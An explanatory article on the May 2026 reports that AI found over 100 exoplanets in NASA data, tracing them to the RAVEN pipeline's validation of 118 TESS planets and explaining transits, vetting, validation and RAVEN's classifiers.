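# The May 2026 report of over 100 exoplanets found by AI in NASA telescope archives

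## What was reported in May 2026 and what the words mean

An exoplanet is a planet that orbits a star other than the Sun. In May 2026, news sites, blogs and social media accounts reported that an artificial intelligence (AI) system had found more than a hundred exoplanets in old data from a NASA space telescope. Some reports said the telescope was Kepler. The reports were very probably based on the work of RAVEN, a computer program that astronomers at the University of Warwick built to search data from a different NASA telescope, the Transiting Exoplanet Survey Satellite (TESS). RAVEN uses machine learning, which means it learns patterns from a large set of examples. The Warwick group used it to validate 118 planets, which means they calculated that a planet was by far the most likely cause of each signal. Only 31 of the 118 were new detections.

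### From a March press release to the May headlines

The group announced its results on 25 March 2026 in a University of Warwick press release, *AI approach uncovers dozens of hidden planets in NASA’s TESS data*. The astronomers had searched observations of more than 2.2 million stars from TESS's first four years for planets with orbits shorter than 16 days. Besides the validated planets, they listed over 2,000 candidates, nearly 1,000 of them new.

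ScienceDaily, a website that republishes press releases, ran the story at the start of May under the headline "Powerful AI finds 100+ hidden planets in NASA data". Other sites based their reports on ScienceDaily's. Neural Daily's blog post *AI Discovers 100+ Hidden Exoplanets in NASA Data Including Rare Extreme Worlds* (2026) links to ScienceDaily as its source and correctly names the telescope as TESS.

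The link between RAVEN and the accounts that named Kepler is an inference. Their number of planets and their wording about hidden planets in NASA data match the RAVEN results, and their date matches the ScienceDaily repost, so only the telescope is wrong. The press release may have contributed to the mistake, because the Warwick astronomers compared their results with Kepler's and the university illustrated the release with a picture of Kepler-11, a star with six known planets.

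Older headlines could also have contributed. Space.com's *AI discovers over 300 unknown exoplanets in Kepler telescope data* was about ExoMiner, a NASA program that validated 301 planets in 2021. All 301 were already on Kepler's list of candidates, according to NASA's *New Deep Learning Method Adds 301 Planets to Kepler’s Total Count*. The closest real match to "over a hundred new candidates in Kepler data" dates from December 2021, when SciTechDaily's *Exoplanet Bonanza* (2021) and NASA's *Discovery Alert* covered 172 candidates from a fully automated search. No known announcement from May 2026 fits that description. *DELOS* (2026), a paper posted that month, presents a new AI method for finding weak transits in Kepler data, but the news items described here do not refer to it.

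Some reports made the same mix-up with a second TESS result from those weeks. *The T16 Planet Hunt* (Roth, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) listed 11,554 candidates from the first year of TESS data, 10,091 of them new. *10,091 New Exoplanet Candidates Found In Largest Single Discovery Yet* (Carpineti, 2026) reported this accurately on 1 May. Two days later, *Astronomers Uncover 10,000 New Exoplanet Candidates, Potentially Tripling Known Alien Worlds* (Emeditor, 2026) attributed the candidates to Kepler's K2 mission and named a "lead author" who is not among the paper's fifteen authors. On 18 May, *How Did AI Find 11,554 Hidden Exoplanets in One Telescope's Data?* (The Deep Rabbit Hole, 2026) attributed the 11,554 total to Kepler and conflated it with ExoMiner's 301 planets.

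Anyone can catch both errors by comparing the number of stars. NASA says the Kepler mission observed somewhat more than 200,000. The Warwick group searched about ten times as many, and the T16 light curves cover 54 million.

The other common error concerns the status of the planets. On 10 May The Rundown AI (2026), a technology newsletter, posted that an AI had "confirmed 118 new planets". The same post placed "hundreds" of them in the Neptunian desert, a range of very short orbits where Neptune-sized planets are rare, which is more planets than the post's own total. Space.com named the right telescope in Lea's *100 new alien worlds* (2026) but wrote that astronomers had "discovered" over 100 new worlds, when 87 of the 118 signals had already been detected. Other reports described the planets as only candidates. Astronomers use "confirmed", "discovered" and "candidate" to mean different things,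 and understanding the differences requires some knowledge of how the telescopes detect planets.

### The transit method

Kepler and TESS detect planets indirectly, by repeatedly measuring the brightness of many stars. Astronomers turn the measurements for each star into a light curve, a record of its brightness over time. If a planet's orbit is edge-on to the telescope, the planet crosses in front of its star once per orbit and blocks a little of the light. This dimming is called a transit. The time from one dip to the next is the length of the planet's year, and the depth of the dip depends on the planet's size.

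Most planets never transit, because their orbits are tilted the wrong way. The chance of the right alignment drops quickly with distance from the star, so the method is better at finding planets on close orbits. Even so, Roth and colleagues note that it accounts for about three quarters of all confirmed exoplanets.

The arithmetic follows from the areas of two discs. A planet hides a share of the star's disc equal to its own area divided by the star's, and since area goes with the square of the radius:

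depth = (planet radius / star radius)²

The Sun's radius is about 695,700 kilometres. For three planets of the solar system, as a distant observer would see them cross the Sun, the formula gives these depths:

| Planet | Radius (km) | Planet radius / Sun's radius | Depth of the dip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 6,371 | 0.0092 | 0.0084% (84 parts per million) |
| Neptune | 24,622 | 0.0354 | 0.125% (1,250 parts per million) |
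| Jupiter | 69,911 | 0.1005 | 1.01% (10,100 parts per million) |

Jupiter is eleven times as wide as Earth, but the dip it causes in a star's light is 120 times as deep, so giant planets are much easier to find than small ones.

The size of the star matters just as much. *Two Validated Planets and 179 Candidates From a TESS Faint Star Transit Search* (Lastovka, Barclay and colleagues, 2026) lists a candidate slightly smaller than Earth, TIC 198079261.01, around a star with 0.123 times the Sun's radius. The formula gives a dip of about 0.5%, roughly sixty times deeper than the dip Earth causes when it passes in front of the Sun.

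Astronomers can also calculate a planet's size from the dip in its star's light. TIC 220432308 b, one of the planets that Lastovka and colleagues validated, dims its star by 182 parts per million. The star has 1.40 times the Sun's radius, so the formula gives a planet of about 2.1 Earth radii. They report 2.26, with an uncertainty of 0.53. The formula treats the star as an evenly bright disc, but real stars look darker towards the edge, so astronomers fit a more detailed model. Both methods depend on the measurement of the star's radius, so if the star is 10% larger than astronomers think, the planet is too.

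### Folding the light curve

A dip of 84 parts per million can easily be smaller than the random scatter between brightness measurements, so a search program has to combine many transits by phase folding. It picks a trial period, say three days, cuts the light curve into pieces of that length and stacks them. If a planet orbits every three days, its dips line up in the stack and reinforce one another, whereas with the wrong trial period they land in different places and blur into the background. The program tries many periods and keeps those at which a clear dip remains.

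The trial periods have to be close together because a small error adds up with every orbit. Suppose the planet's true period is three days and the trial period is off by 0.01 days, about 14 minutes. After 27 days the planet has made nine orbits and the last dip is out of place by about two hours, almost the full length of a transit of TIC 220432308 b. After four years the error has grown to nearly five days. A longer record therefore needs much more closely spaced trial periods and far more computing. Lastovka and colleagues found that this took so much computing that they joined only consecutive observations in their first pass.

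The reward for stacking is a better signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of a signal measured against the scatter in the data. For a single transit the ratio is:

signal-to-noise of one transit = (depth / scatter of one measurement) × √(number of measurements during the transit)

With N transits, this figure grows by a factor of √N. Every transit lowers the star's measured brightness, so the dips from N transits add up to N times one dip. Random errors make some measurements too high and others too low, so they partly cancel and their total grows only as √N. Dividing N by √N gives √N.

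Kepler's search program required a signal-to-noise ratio of about 7. If a single transit of a planet has a ratio of 2, far too weak to trust, combining twelve transits raises it to 6.9 and combining thirteen raises it to 7.2, so the planet needs thirteen. Thirteen transits take a little over five weeks on a three-day orbit, but more than twelve years on a one-year orbit, which is longer than Kepler operated.

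The square-root rule assumes that the errors in different measurements are independent. Telescopes and stars also produce slow drifts, which affect many neighbouring measurements together and so cancel less well. Lastovka and colleagues apply the rule to a planned ultraviolet telescope and warn that these drifts may make the true gain smaller.

### What else can dim a star

A threshold-crossing event is a periodic dip in a star's brightness that passes a program's detection limit. At that point, nobody has judged what caused the dip. In the next step, vetting, astronomers or their software test whether something other than a planet explains it.

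Most events fail. The search by Lastovka and colleagues produced 47,823 of them, and vetting left 262 candidates. Some 46,447 events, or 97%, were false alarms, meaning transit-like signals that noise or the instrument had produced. Another 1,114 were false positives: real astronomical events that look like a planet's transit. False positives are far fewer but harder to remove, since the star's light really does dim on a regular schedule. The usual ones are:

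- Eclipsing binaries, which are pairs of stars that pass in front of each other. An eclipse normally blocks much more light than a planet would, but if one star only clips the edge of the other the dip can be shallow.
- Eclipsing binaries behind or beside the target star. If such a pair supplies 1% of the light in the telescope's pixel and an eclipse halves the pair's brightness, the target seems to dim by 0.5%, which is a plausible depth for a planet.
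- Triple systems, in which the target star has a companion that is itself an eclipsing pair.
- Planets that cross a neighbouring star. The planet is real, but astronomers who assign it to the wrong star will get its size wrong.
- Brown dwarfs (objects between planets and stars in mass) and the smallest stars. They are about as wide as Jupiter, so they block about as much light.

Changes in a star's own brightness can also be mistaken for a planet. Universe Today's *Scouring TESS Data With AI Reveals a Hundred New Exoplanets* lists them, along with instrument signals, among the false positives that the Warwick group had to deal with. Other astronomers would call the instrument signals false alarms.

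Light from neighbouring stars is a particular problem for TESS because several stars often fall within one pixel. Each pixel covers a square of sky about 21 arcseconds wide, roughly a ninetieth of the full Moon's width.

### Candidate, validated planet, confirmed planet

*Validation of Ariel candidates orbiting K-M stars* (2026) notes that usage varies from paper to paper, then sets its own definitions. The definitions below are similar.

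A candidate is a signal that has passed vetting but that nobody has yet shown to be a planet. One candidate from the search by Lastovka and colleagues, TIC 55401933.01, was nearly classed as a planet. The group ran it through TRICERATOPS, a program that calculates the probability that a signal comes from a transiting planet and the probability of each of a list of other explanations. The false positive probability is the total for all explanations other than a planet around the target star. In the first run it was 1.3%, just under the group's limit of 1.5%. Because the result varies somewhat from run to run, they repeated the calculation twenty times. The average was 5.3%, which was above the limit, so TIC 55401933.01 remained a candidate.

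A validated planet is a candidate whose calculated probability of being a planet passes a set limit. According to *Rescuing Kepler's False Positives* (2026), astronomers generally require a false positive probability below 1%, though the figure depends on the program. One validated planet, TIC 220432308 b, had an average false positive probability of 0.8% over twenty runs. The chance that its signal came from a nearby star was 0.09%, below the limit of 0.1%.

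Validation means that a candidate is very probably a planet. The reliability of that probability depends on which alternative explanations were considered and how well their frequency was estimated. If each of 118 planets had a 1% chance of being something else, the most a 1% limit would allow, and those probabilities were right, about one of them would probably not be a planet. Very large planets are hard to validate because a light curve cannot distinguish them from brown dwarfs and small stars. Lastovka and colleagues set aside seven of the ten candidates that met their limits in the first run because each was more than eight times as wide as Earth.

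A planet is confirmed when a second kind of observation, usually a measurement of its mass, supports the detection. Roth and colleagues confirmed one of their candidates, around the star TIC 183374187, using the radial velocity method with the Magellan telescopes in Chile. This method measures how the colours in a star's light shift as a planet's gravity moves the star slightly towards and away from the Earth. The size of the shift gives the planet's mass. The confirmed planet is a hot Jupiter, a gas giant very close to its star.

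By these definitions the 118 RAVEN planets are validated. "Confirmed" is wrong for them as a group, and "candidates" undersells the work.

Validated and confirmed planets are easily confused because astronomers and NASA often call both "confirmed". NASA explained the difference in its ExoMiner announcement, then a few paragraphs later called the 301 validated planets "newly confirmed". The main public catalogue, the NASA Exoplanet Archive, does not separate them either. Its *Exoplanet Criteria for Inclusion in the Archive* requires enough follow-up and validation to make a false positive unlikely, but does not explicitly require a measured mass. Of the archive's 6,366 planets, 2,177 have a measured mass and 1,095 have a minimum mass, which leaves at least 3,000 with neither.

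"Confirmed" has another meaning in TESS work. *RAVEN* (2025), the paper that introduced the Warwick program, uses "Confirmed Planets" only for planets that TESS itself discovered, including those that have only been validated.

The archive's staff remove a planet from the catalogue when a later peer-reviewed analysis finds another cause for its signal, according to *The NASA Exoplanet Archive and Exoplanet Follow-up Observing Program* (Christiansen, McElroy and colleagues, 2025). This happened to a planet reported around Alpha Centauri B, one of the Sun's nearest neighbours.

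### Kepler, K2 and TESS

NASA launched Kepler in 2009 and pointed it at a single patch of sky, where it observed more than 100,000 stars for four years without a long break. Then two of the wheels that kept it steady failed, and NASA used the telescope for a new mission, K2, which observed a series of new fields for about 80 days each. K2 ended in 2018.

TESS, launched the same year, has four small cameras that together cover a strip of sky 24 degrees by 96 degrees, called a sector. It watches each sector for 27 days before turning to the next, and has now covered nearly the whole sky. Sectors overlap near the ecliptic poles, the points at right angles to the plane of the Earth's orbit. The stars in the search by Lastovka and colleagues each lay in between four and 46 sectors.

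| | Kepler | K2 | TESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of sky | One field | A series of fields | Nearly the whole sky |
| Continuous watch on a star | Four years | About 80 days | 27 days, longer where sectors overlap |
| "Confirmed" planets in the archive | 2,787 | 549 | 936 |
| Candidates not yet settled | 1,977 | 976 | 4,835 |

The counts come from the NASA Exoplanet Archive and include validated planets. The TESS candidates are those on the mission's own list, which does not include all of the thousands found by the T16 search.

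NASA says that Kepler looked more deeply at its small patch of sky, while TESS mainly looks for planets around nearby stars. Nearby stars tend to be bright, which makes it easier to measure their planets' masses from the ground. Kepler watched its stars for longer, so it could see a planet with a one-year orbit cross its star four times, whereas a single TESS sector would catch one transit at most and usually none. The Warwick group's 16-day limit suits the TESS data, but it meant their search could not have found a planet with an orbit like the Earth's.

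## How RAVEN finds and judges a planet

RAVEN (RAnking and Validation of ExoplaNets) is a pipeline, a chain of programs that each work on the output of the one before. It starts with a conventional transit search, without machine learning, which produces millions of periodic dips, nearly all of them spurious. Machine learning then compares each dip with examples of planets and of other things that look like planets. A further calculation accounts for how common each of those things is. *Automatic search for transiting planets in TESS-SPOC FFIs with RAVEN* (Lafarga, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026) describes the search that produced the 118 new planets.

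### The stars

The group searched 2,259,830 stars using light curves from TESS's full-frame images, which the satellite took every 30 minutes in its first two years and every 10 minutes in the next two. The mission's Science Processing Operations Center makes light curves from these images for up to 160,000 stars per sector. It gives priority to stars that TESS also observes every two minutes and to bright or nearby stars. It fills the remaining places with the brightest other stars that contribute at least 80% of the light in their measured pixels.

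Doyle, Armstrong and colleagues (2024), in *The TESS SPOC FFI Target Sample Explored with Gaia*, matched about 2.9 million of these stars with data from Gaia, a European satellite that measured the distances and properties of stars. For the RAVEN search, the astronomers kept only stars brighter than magnitude 14, which is roughly 1,600 times fainter than the faintest star visible to the naked eye. Each star's parallax, the measurement that gives its distance, also had to be accurate to better than 20%. Finally, they kept only main-sequence stars, which, like the Sun, still fuse hydrogen in their cores. Giant stars are poor targets because a planet blocks too little of their light.

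Doyle and colleagues found that most of the stars had only two or three sectors of data, or 54 to 81 days. That is enough for three to five transits of a planet with a 16-day orbit, the longest the search covered, if none falls in a gap in the data.

### The search for dips

Many stars brighten and fade slowly, for instance as dark spots rotate in and out of view. RAVEN removes these changes with a Savitzky-Golay filter, which slides a four-day window along the light curve and fits a smooth curve, a third-degree polynomial, to the measurements inside it. The polynomial can change direction at most twice within the window, so it can follow a slow drift but not a dip that lasts a few hours. The transits therefore remain after RAVEN subtracts the fitted curve.

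The program then looks for repeating dips with box least squares (BLS), a method that Kovács, Zucker and Mazeh (2002) introduced in *A box-fitting algorithm in the search for periodic transits*. It describes a light curve with just two brightness levels, a high one for most of the orbit and a low one during the transit. For each trial period the program folds the light curve and tries the low stretch, or box, at many positions and widths. It keeps the box that leaves the smallest squared differences between the measurements and the two levels. At the correct period the strength of the fit is:

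strength = depth × √(r × (1 − r))

The share of the orbit that the planet spends in transit is r. Suppose a planet dims its star by 1,000 parts per million for three hours. On a five-day orbit, r is 0.025 and the strength is 156 parts per million. If the orbit took 15 days and the transit still lasted three hours, the strength would fall to 91 parts per million. Planets on longer orbits are therefore harder to find even when their dips are equally deep.

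RAVEN repeats this for periods from 0.5 to 16 days, using graphics processors to test many periods at once. Lafarga and colleagues stopped at 16 days because longer periods would need several sectors of data and would probably introduce different kinds of instrumental error.

The result for each star is a graph of strength against period, in which a planet should produce a tall peak. After levelling the graph's baseline, the program measures how far each peak stands out:

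signal detection efficiency = (height of peak − median height) / median absolute deviation

The median absolute deviation is the typical distance between a point on the graph and the median. Kovács and colleagues originally used the mean and the standard deviation, but a strong planet signal raises both, which makes its own peak look less exceptional. The median is much less sensitive to a few tall peaks.

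RAVEN takes the five highest peaks for each star, but one planet can produce several of them. If a planet orbits every four days, folding at eight days gives two dips half a cycle apart, and the box fits one of them. Folding at two days lines up all the dips but mixes them with stretches of normal brightness, so the combined dip is half as deep. These related periods are the signal's harmonics. RAVEN goes through the peaks from the strongest down and skips any at half or double a period it has already chosen. If the eight-day peak is the tallest, RAVEN keeps it and discards the true four-day period. It also doesn't skip harmonics at a third or three times the period.

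Finally, the program discards signals with a detection efficiency of 7 or less, or with a multiple event statistic of 0.8 or less. The multiple event statistic is another estimate of the signal-to-noise ratio of all the transits combined. The group had added artificial transits to real TESS light curves and found that the search recovered fewer of them below these limits.

The search produced 5,664,552 signals around 1,812,914 stars. Four out of five stars searched had at least one signal, far too many for most of the signals to be planets. Many had periods of around 14 days, about half the length of a TESS sector, which suggests that the instrument caused them.

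Lafarga and colleagues also checked which known signals the search had missed. The TESS mission keeps its own list of candidates, called TESS Objects of Interest, many of which other astronomers have since confirmed or ruled out. The search recovered 2,633 (85%) of the 3,098 listed objects that orbited the group's stars at suitable periods. The 465 it missed include 91 listed as known or confirmed planets. The search did worse on a separate list of candidates reported by the wider community, recovering 615 of 1,146.

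Most of the missed signals were shallow or noisy, or belonged to stars with more than one candidate. Of the 92 such stars on the mission's list, the search found more than one candidate around only 39. RAVEN does not remove a planet's transits from the light curve before looking for the next planet, so the harmonics of one strong signal can take up several of the five places.

### The training examples

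The group trained RAVEN to tell real planets from other signals using simulated examples with known answers. Andreas Hadjigeorghiou, who led the program's development, credited RAVEN's strength to this dataset, which contains "hundreds of thousands" of simulated events, according to the University of Warwick release. In *Exoplanet Validation with Machine Learning*, the 2020 study whose framework RAVEN adapts, Armstrong, Gamper and Damoulas used Kepler signals that astronomers had already classified, but they warned that a program trained this way can inherit mistakes in the earlier classifications.

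Cui, Armstrong and colleagues (2026) explain the simulations in a companion study, *Demographics of Close-In TESS Exoplanets Orbiting FGK Main-sequence Stars*. They began with about 1.2 million real TESS stars that had no known planet candidates and showed no sign of a hidden companion star in Gaia data. They gave a star a simulated planet with a period between 0.5 and 16 days, a radius between 1 and 16 times the Earth's and a random orbital tilt. If the planet transited and the dip was at least 300 parts per million deep, they added the dip to the star's real TESS light curve, so that the simulated signal sat in real noise.

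The group made one set of planets in which each kind is about as common as Kepler's results suggest, and another that spreads them evenly over the logarithms of period and size. They also simulated seven kinds of false positive:

| Scenario | What causes the dip |
|---|---|
| Eclipsing binary | A companion star passes in front of the target |
| Background eclipsing binary | The target's light blends with that of an unrelated eclipsing pair |
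| Hierarchical eclipsing binary | The target has a distant companion that is itself an eclipsing pair |
| Hierarchical transiting planet | A planet crosses an unseen companion star of the target |
| Nearby eclipsing binary | A neighbouring star is an eclipsing pair, and its light spills into the target's pixels |
| Nearby hierarchical eclipsing binary | The same, but the neighbour is a triple system |
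| Nearby transiting planet | A planet crosses a neighbouring star |

RAVEN's developers tried an eighth scenario, a planet crossing an unrelated star in the background, but dropped it because fewer than 500 in a million attempts produced a usable signal. They made at least 30,000 examples for each of the other seven scenarios, and more than 100,000 for most of them.

The group then ran the simulated light curves through the same search as the real ones. They trained RAVEN only on signals that the search had recovered with nearly the right period and transit time. For eclipsing binaries, they also accepted half or double the true period. Two similar stars eclipse each other twice per orbit, so a search often finds half the true period.

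The last set of examples comes from real data, because nobody has a complete model of the starspots, pulsations and instrument faults that can produce dips. The group drew signals at random from the search's own output, leaving out the mission's listed objects and the very strongest signals, and labelled them all as false. They call these non-simulated false positives. Some must be real planets by chance, but very few, since the whole search eventually produced 2,170 good candidates from its 5.7 million signals, or about one in 2,600.

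### The classifiers

RAVEN reduces each signal to a list of numbers, or features. They describe:

- the star, including its brightness, colour, size and distance;
- the transit, including its period, depth and duration;
- the strength of the signal;
- the share of the light that comes from the target and from its neighbours;
- the shape of the dip.

The program assesses a signal's shape with a self-organising map, which arranges folded light curves on a grid so that similar ones lie close together. The signal's place on the grid indicates whether its shape is more typical of planets or of false positives. For example, a small planet usually causes a flat-bottomed dip, while a grazing eclipse between two stars causes a V-shaped one.

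RAVEN then feeds these features to two types of classifier. The first, gradient boosting, uses decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the dip is deeper than 1%, to reach a score. It builds many small trees in succession, fitting each one to the errors left by the earlier trees, and adds up their scores. The second, a Gaussian process classifier, averages over many smooth functions that could link the features to the chance of a planet, giving more weight to those that fit the training examples well. RAVEN takes the mean of the two classifiers' scores, which reduces the effect of a mistake that only one of them makes.

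Each classifier compares planets with only one kind of false positive. There are 16 classifiers, two for each of the seven simulated kinds and two for the non-simulated set. The group used 80% of the examples for training, 10% for adjusting the models and 10% for testing them. Every training set contained equal numbers of planets and false positives.

RAVEN is a narrow kind of AI. Each of its classifiers takes a list of measurements and returns a number between 0, for a false positive, and 1, for a planet. Unlike the language models behind chatbots, RAVEN cannot read a paper or explain its decisions in words.

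The comparison with the non-simulated set comes first because it removes the most signals. Lafarga and colleagues kept only signals that scored at least 0.9, a limit they chose after seeing that every test signal above 0.87 clearly looked like a transit. This reduced 5,664,552 signals to 14,815, removing most of the 14-day signals and most of those from the second to fifth peaks. Most of the remaining signals were still false positives, mainly various kinds of eclipsing stars.

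### From a score to a probability

A score of 0.99 does not yet mean a 99% chance of a planet. The classifiers have seen as many false positives of each kind as planets, and the real sky does not contain equal numbers. RAVEN corrects for this with a prior, an estimate of how likely each explanation is before anyone looks at the details of the signal. Armstrong and colleagues give the general formula. For a planet and one kind of false positive, it becomes:

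posterior = (score × planet prior) / (score × planet prior + (1 − score) × false positive prior)

The posterior is the probability that the signal is a planet rather than that false positive, given both kinds of evidence. The formula works only if the scores behave like probabilities, so that about 95% of test signals scoring 0.95 are planets. Cui and colleagues report that RAVEN's scores generally meet this condition, most reliably above 0.9.

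The prior accounts for how often a scenario occurs, how often it produces a dip that TESS can detect and how often the search recovers such a dip. It also includes the probability that the dip comes from the target star rather than a neighbour. RAVEN calculates this probability using the method in *The positional probability and true host star identification of TESS exoplanet candidates* (2023). When one star in a crowded patch of pixels dims, the centre of the light moves slightly away from it. The program models the pixels using every catalogued star within 168 arcseconds, or about eight TESS pixels. It then calculates, for each star, how the centre would move if that star dimmed, and compares the results with the movement TESS recorded.

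RAVEN also uses data from the Gaia satellite to adjust its priors. One Gaia statistic rises when a star's movement does not fit that of a single star. RAVEN raises the priors for the two scenarios with a hidden companion (the hierarchical eclipsing binary and the hierarchical transiting planet) when this statistic is high, and lowers them when it is very low.

In an example with invented numbers, two signals both score 0.995 against a background eclipsing binary, but one would be a common kind of planet and the other a rare kind.

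| Invented example | Common planet | Rare planet |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier score | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Planet prior | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Background eclipsing binary prior | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 |
| Posterior | 0.999 | 0.952 |

For the rare planet, the top of the formula is 0.995 × 0.0002, or 0.000199. The binary adds 0.005 × 0.002, or 0.00001, to the bottom, so the planet's probability is 0.000199 / 0.000209, or 0.952. This is below the usual 99% limit for validation, which the common planet passes with the same classifier score. The rare planet would need a score of about 0.999 to pass. This is reasonable, since about one in 21 signals like it would really be a binary, but it makes unusual planets harder to validate.

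The example puts all the rarity into the prior to keep the arithmetic simple. In RAVEN, much of it enters earlier, through the training set. Few of the simulated planets lie in the Neptunian desert, because Kepler found few there, and the classifiers tend to give lower scores to signals in that region. Lafarga and colleagues argue that any planet validated in the desert must therefore have other convincing features. But the result depends on Kepler's estimates being right where Kepler found the fewest planets. Cui and colleagues found that two of those estimates, both for parts of the desert, were oddly high compared with the surrounding ones.

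### Why the lowest probability counts

RAVEN gives each signal seven posteriors, one for each simulated kind of false positive, and uses the lowest as the final score because a planet has to be a better explanation than every alternative. Lafarga and colleagues give the example of a signal with a posterior of 0.8 against a background eclipsing binary and more than 0.99 against everything else. Its final score is 0.8. If the other six posteriors were all 0.995, the average of all seven would be 0.97, which would hide the serious possibility of a background eclipsing binary.

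The lowest posterior slightly overstates the total probability of a planet, because it leaves out the other six alternatives. If all seven posteriors were 0.99, each false positive would be 1/99 as likely as a planet, and together they would be 7/99 as likely. The chance of a planet would then be 99 in 106, or about 93%. This is the worst case, and the difference is small when one alternative is much more plausible than the rest. TRICERATOPS, the validation program that Lastovka and colleagues used, avoids the problem by adding up the probabilities of all the alternatives.

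### From 3,899 signals to 143

After this step 3,899 signals had a final score of at least 0.9. The astronomers then fitted a more detailed transit model to each one and applied five more checks:

| Reason for removal | Signals removed |
|---|---|
| Less than a 50% chance that the dip is on the target star | 530 |
| Depth differs from the average by more than half in some sector, or is below 200 parts per million there | 624 |
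| Period is clearly a harmonic of the true one | 79 |
| Fewer than two complete transits | 34 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio below 3 in the detailed fit | 461 |

This left 2,170 candidates, though the published figures for the separate checks add up to one removal too few to reach that number. The astronomers did the harmonic check by eye. The classifiers could not do it because their training set contained no planets with the wrong period.

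The group set stricter conditions for validation. A candidate needed at least three complete transits and a radius no more than eight times the Earth's. Its final score and its score against the non-simulated set both had to reach 0.99. The astronomers then replaced the search's rough values for the period, depth and other properties with those from the detailed fit, reran the classifiers and applied the 0.99 threshold again. They also inspected the candidates by eye and held back ten that were noisy or unclear, though they thought most of these were probably planets. A total of 143 candidates passed, including 25 already known planets.

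The second run eliminated 77 (35%) of the 220 candidates that would otherwise have passed, because of small changes in the measured properties of the same signals. Lafarga and colleagues conclude that such changes can shift the probabilities by a percentage point or more, which is at least the difference between 0.99 and certainty. Requiring both runs to agree is a sensible precaution, but it does not make either probability more precise. The group call for more research into how precise validation is, with RAVEN and other methods.

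### How well it did in tests

The paper that introduced RAVEN tested it on simulated signals that the group had kept out of the training and on 1,367 real ones from the mission's list, which astronomers had already classified as planets or false positives. Lafarga and colleagues report these results:

| Measure | Simulated signals | Real signals |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking: chance that a planet scores higher than a false positive | 99% (97% for nearby transiting planets) | Above 97% |
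| Accuracy: share classified correctly, with the limit at 0.5 | Above 96% (92% for nearby transiting planets) | 91% |
| Precision: share of signals scoring at least 0.9 that are planets | Above 99% | Above 97% |

The classifiers recognised more than 85% of the simulated planets in most comparisons, but only 80% against hierarchical transiting planets and 78% against nearby transiting planets, according to Cui and colleagues. These comparisons are the hardest because the false positive is a real planet crossing a star other than the target, so the shape of the dip is little help in telling the two apart.

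The real signals were a demanding test in one respect, because other astronomers had already removed most of the obvious false positives and had classified many of the remaining signals using follow-up observations that RAVEN did not have. A precision of 97% on this list is good, but it was measured at a threshold of 0.9, and the group used a stricter threshold of 0.99 to validate planets.

RAVEN gave a sample of 709 known planets a median final score of 0.96, so at least half would have failed the limit for validation. The median was 0.84 for the 95 planets that share their star with another known planet, and only 37 of those scored above 0.9. The training set contains no systems with more than one planet. RAVEN did better on these planets when the astronomers first removed the other planets' transits from the light curve, but they could not do this in the main search because they did not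 know in advance which signals were real.

The search itself provides another check. The mission's list classes 360 of the 2,170 candidates as known or confirmed planets and seven as false positives, all eclipsing binaries. That is an error rate of about 2% among the candidates whose status is settled. Of the 143 validated planets, 25 already had a settled status on the list, and none of those is a false positive. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if one validated planet in ten were wrong, there would be a 7% chance of finding no errors among 25.

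### What the simulations leave out

A classifier trained on simulations can misclassify, with high confidence, anything the simulations do not contain. The group addresses this mainly with the non-simulated false positives. These come from real light curves, so they include common kinds of stellar variation and instrumental error, whether or not anyone understands them. A random sample is less likely to include rare kinds. When Lafarga and colleagues looked at the light curves, they marked many suspicious dips next to gaps in the data from sector 18. These dips had passed all the automatic checks.

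RAVEN also has no prior for this comparison, because nobody knows how often such errors occur. It uses the classifier's score as it stands, which in effect assumes that planets and noise are equally common, but noise was far more common among the 5.7 million signals from the search. If one noise signal in a thousand scored above 0.9, more than 5,600 would pass the first filter. The method therefore depends on the later limits on depth and signal-to-noise ratio and on the inspection by eye.

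The group validated nothing larger than eight Earth radii because the seven simulated scenarios do not include brown dwarfs, which can look like giant planets, as can very small stars. The training set has no planets larger than 16 Earth radii. In October 2026, Cui, Armstrong and colleagues reported in the second part of *Demographics of Close-In TESS Exoplanets Orbiting FGK Main-sequence Stars* that the share of artificial planets RAVEN recovers falls sharply above that size. They attribute this partly to the training set, since the classifiers tend to label anything larger as an eclipsing binary.

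Testing RAVEN on more simulations cannot reveal a kind of error that none of them include. The 1,367 real signals are a more independent test, but they cover instrumental noise poorly because people had already removed most of the obvious cases from the mission's list. There is therefore less independent evidence that RAVEN can reject noise than that it can tell planets from eclipsing stars, and rejecting noise matters most for weak signals that nobody had noticed before.

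## What RAVEN found

RAVEN's search found 5,664,552 periodic dips, and 118 of them, about one in 48,000, were newly validated as planets. The table shows how many signals remained after each step. Lafarga and colleagues give totals for the main stages and the number of signals removed by each check in between, so the four counts between 3,899 and 2,170 come from subtraction.

| Step | Signals left | Share kept |
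|---|---|---|
| Periodic dips above the search's limits | 5,664,552 | |
| Score of at least 0.9 against noise | 14,815 | 0.26% |
| Final score of at least 0.9 against simulated false positives | 3,899 | 26% |
| Dip probably on the target star | 3,369 | 86% |
| Depth steady between sectors and at least 200 parts per million | 2,745 | 81% |
| Period not clearly a harmonic | 2,666 | 97% |
| At least two complete transits | 2,632 | 99% |
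| Signal-to-noise ratio of at least 3 (the vetted candidates) | 2,170 | 82% |
| Conditions for validation, first run | 220 | 10% |
| Conditions for validation, second run | 143 | 65% |
| Not already a known planet | 118 | 83% |

The comparison with noise removed the most signals, keeping only one in 380. Nine out of ten vetted candidates then failed the conditions for validation, but they are not necessarily false positives. For example, 207 of them had scores of at least 0.99 and failed only because they were more than eight times as wide as Earth.

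### The 87 planets that others had already detected

The group's comparison with two public lists accounts for all 87 earlier detections:

| Status before the RAVEN search | Validated signals |
|---|---|
| Known or confirmed planet on the mission's list | 25 |
| Planet candidate on the mission's list | 76 |
| Ambiguous planet candidate on the mission's list | 3 |
| Candidate on the community list | 8 |
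| On neither list | 31 |

The mission's list contains signals that the mission's search programs detected and staff at the TESS Science Office then judged promising. Astronomers who run other searches can add their finds to the community list, and the office sometimes promotes these to the mission's list. RAVEN validated 79 planets that were already on the mission's list and eight that were already on the community list. "New" means that a signal was on neither list when the group checked them on 13 August 2025.

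One of the eight community candidates is a doubtful match. The automatic comparison rejected TIC 270471727.01 because RAVEN's transit times did not line up with the listed ones. Lafarga and colleagues accepted it anyway, arguing that the two measurements were more than 6,100 days apart, long enough for a small error in the period to add up. But 6,100 days is almost 17 years, and TESS launched in 2018. The dates they list are 874 days apart, and over that time the transits end up about four days out of step in a 10.5-day orbit. If these are two different signals, the split is 86 and 32, though the validation does not depend on the match.

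### The longer list of candidates

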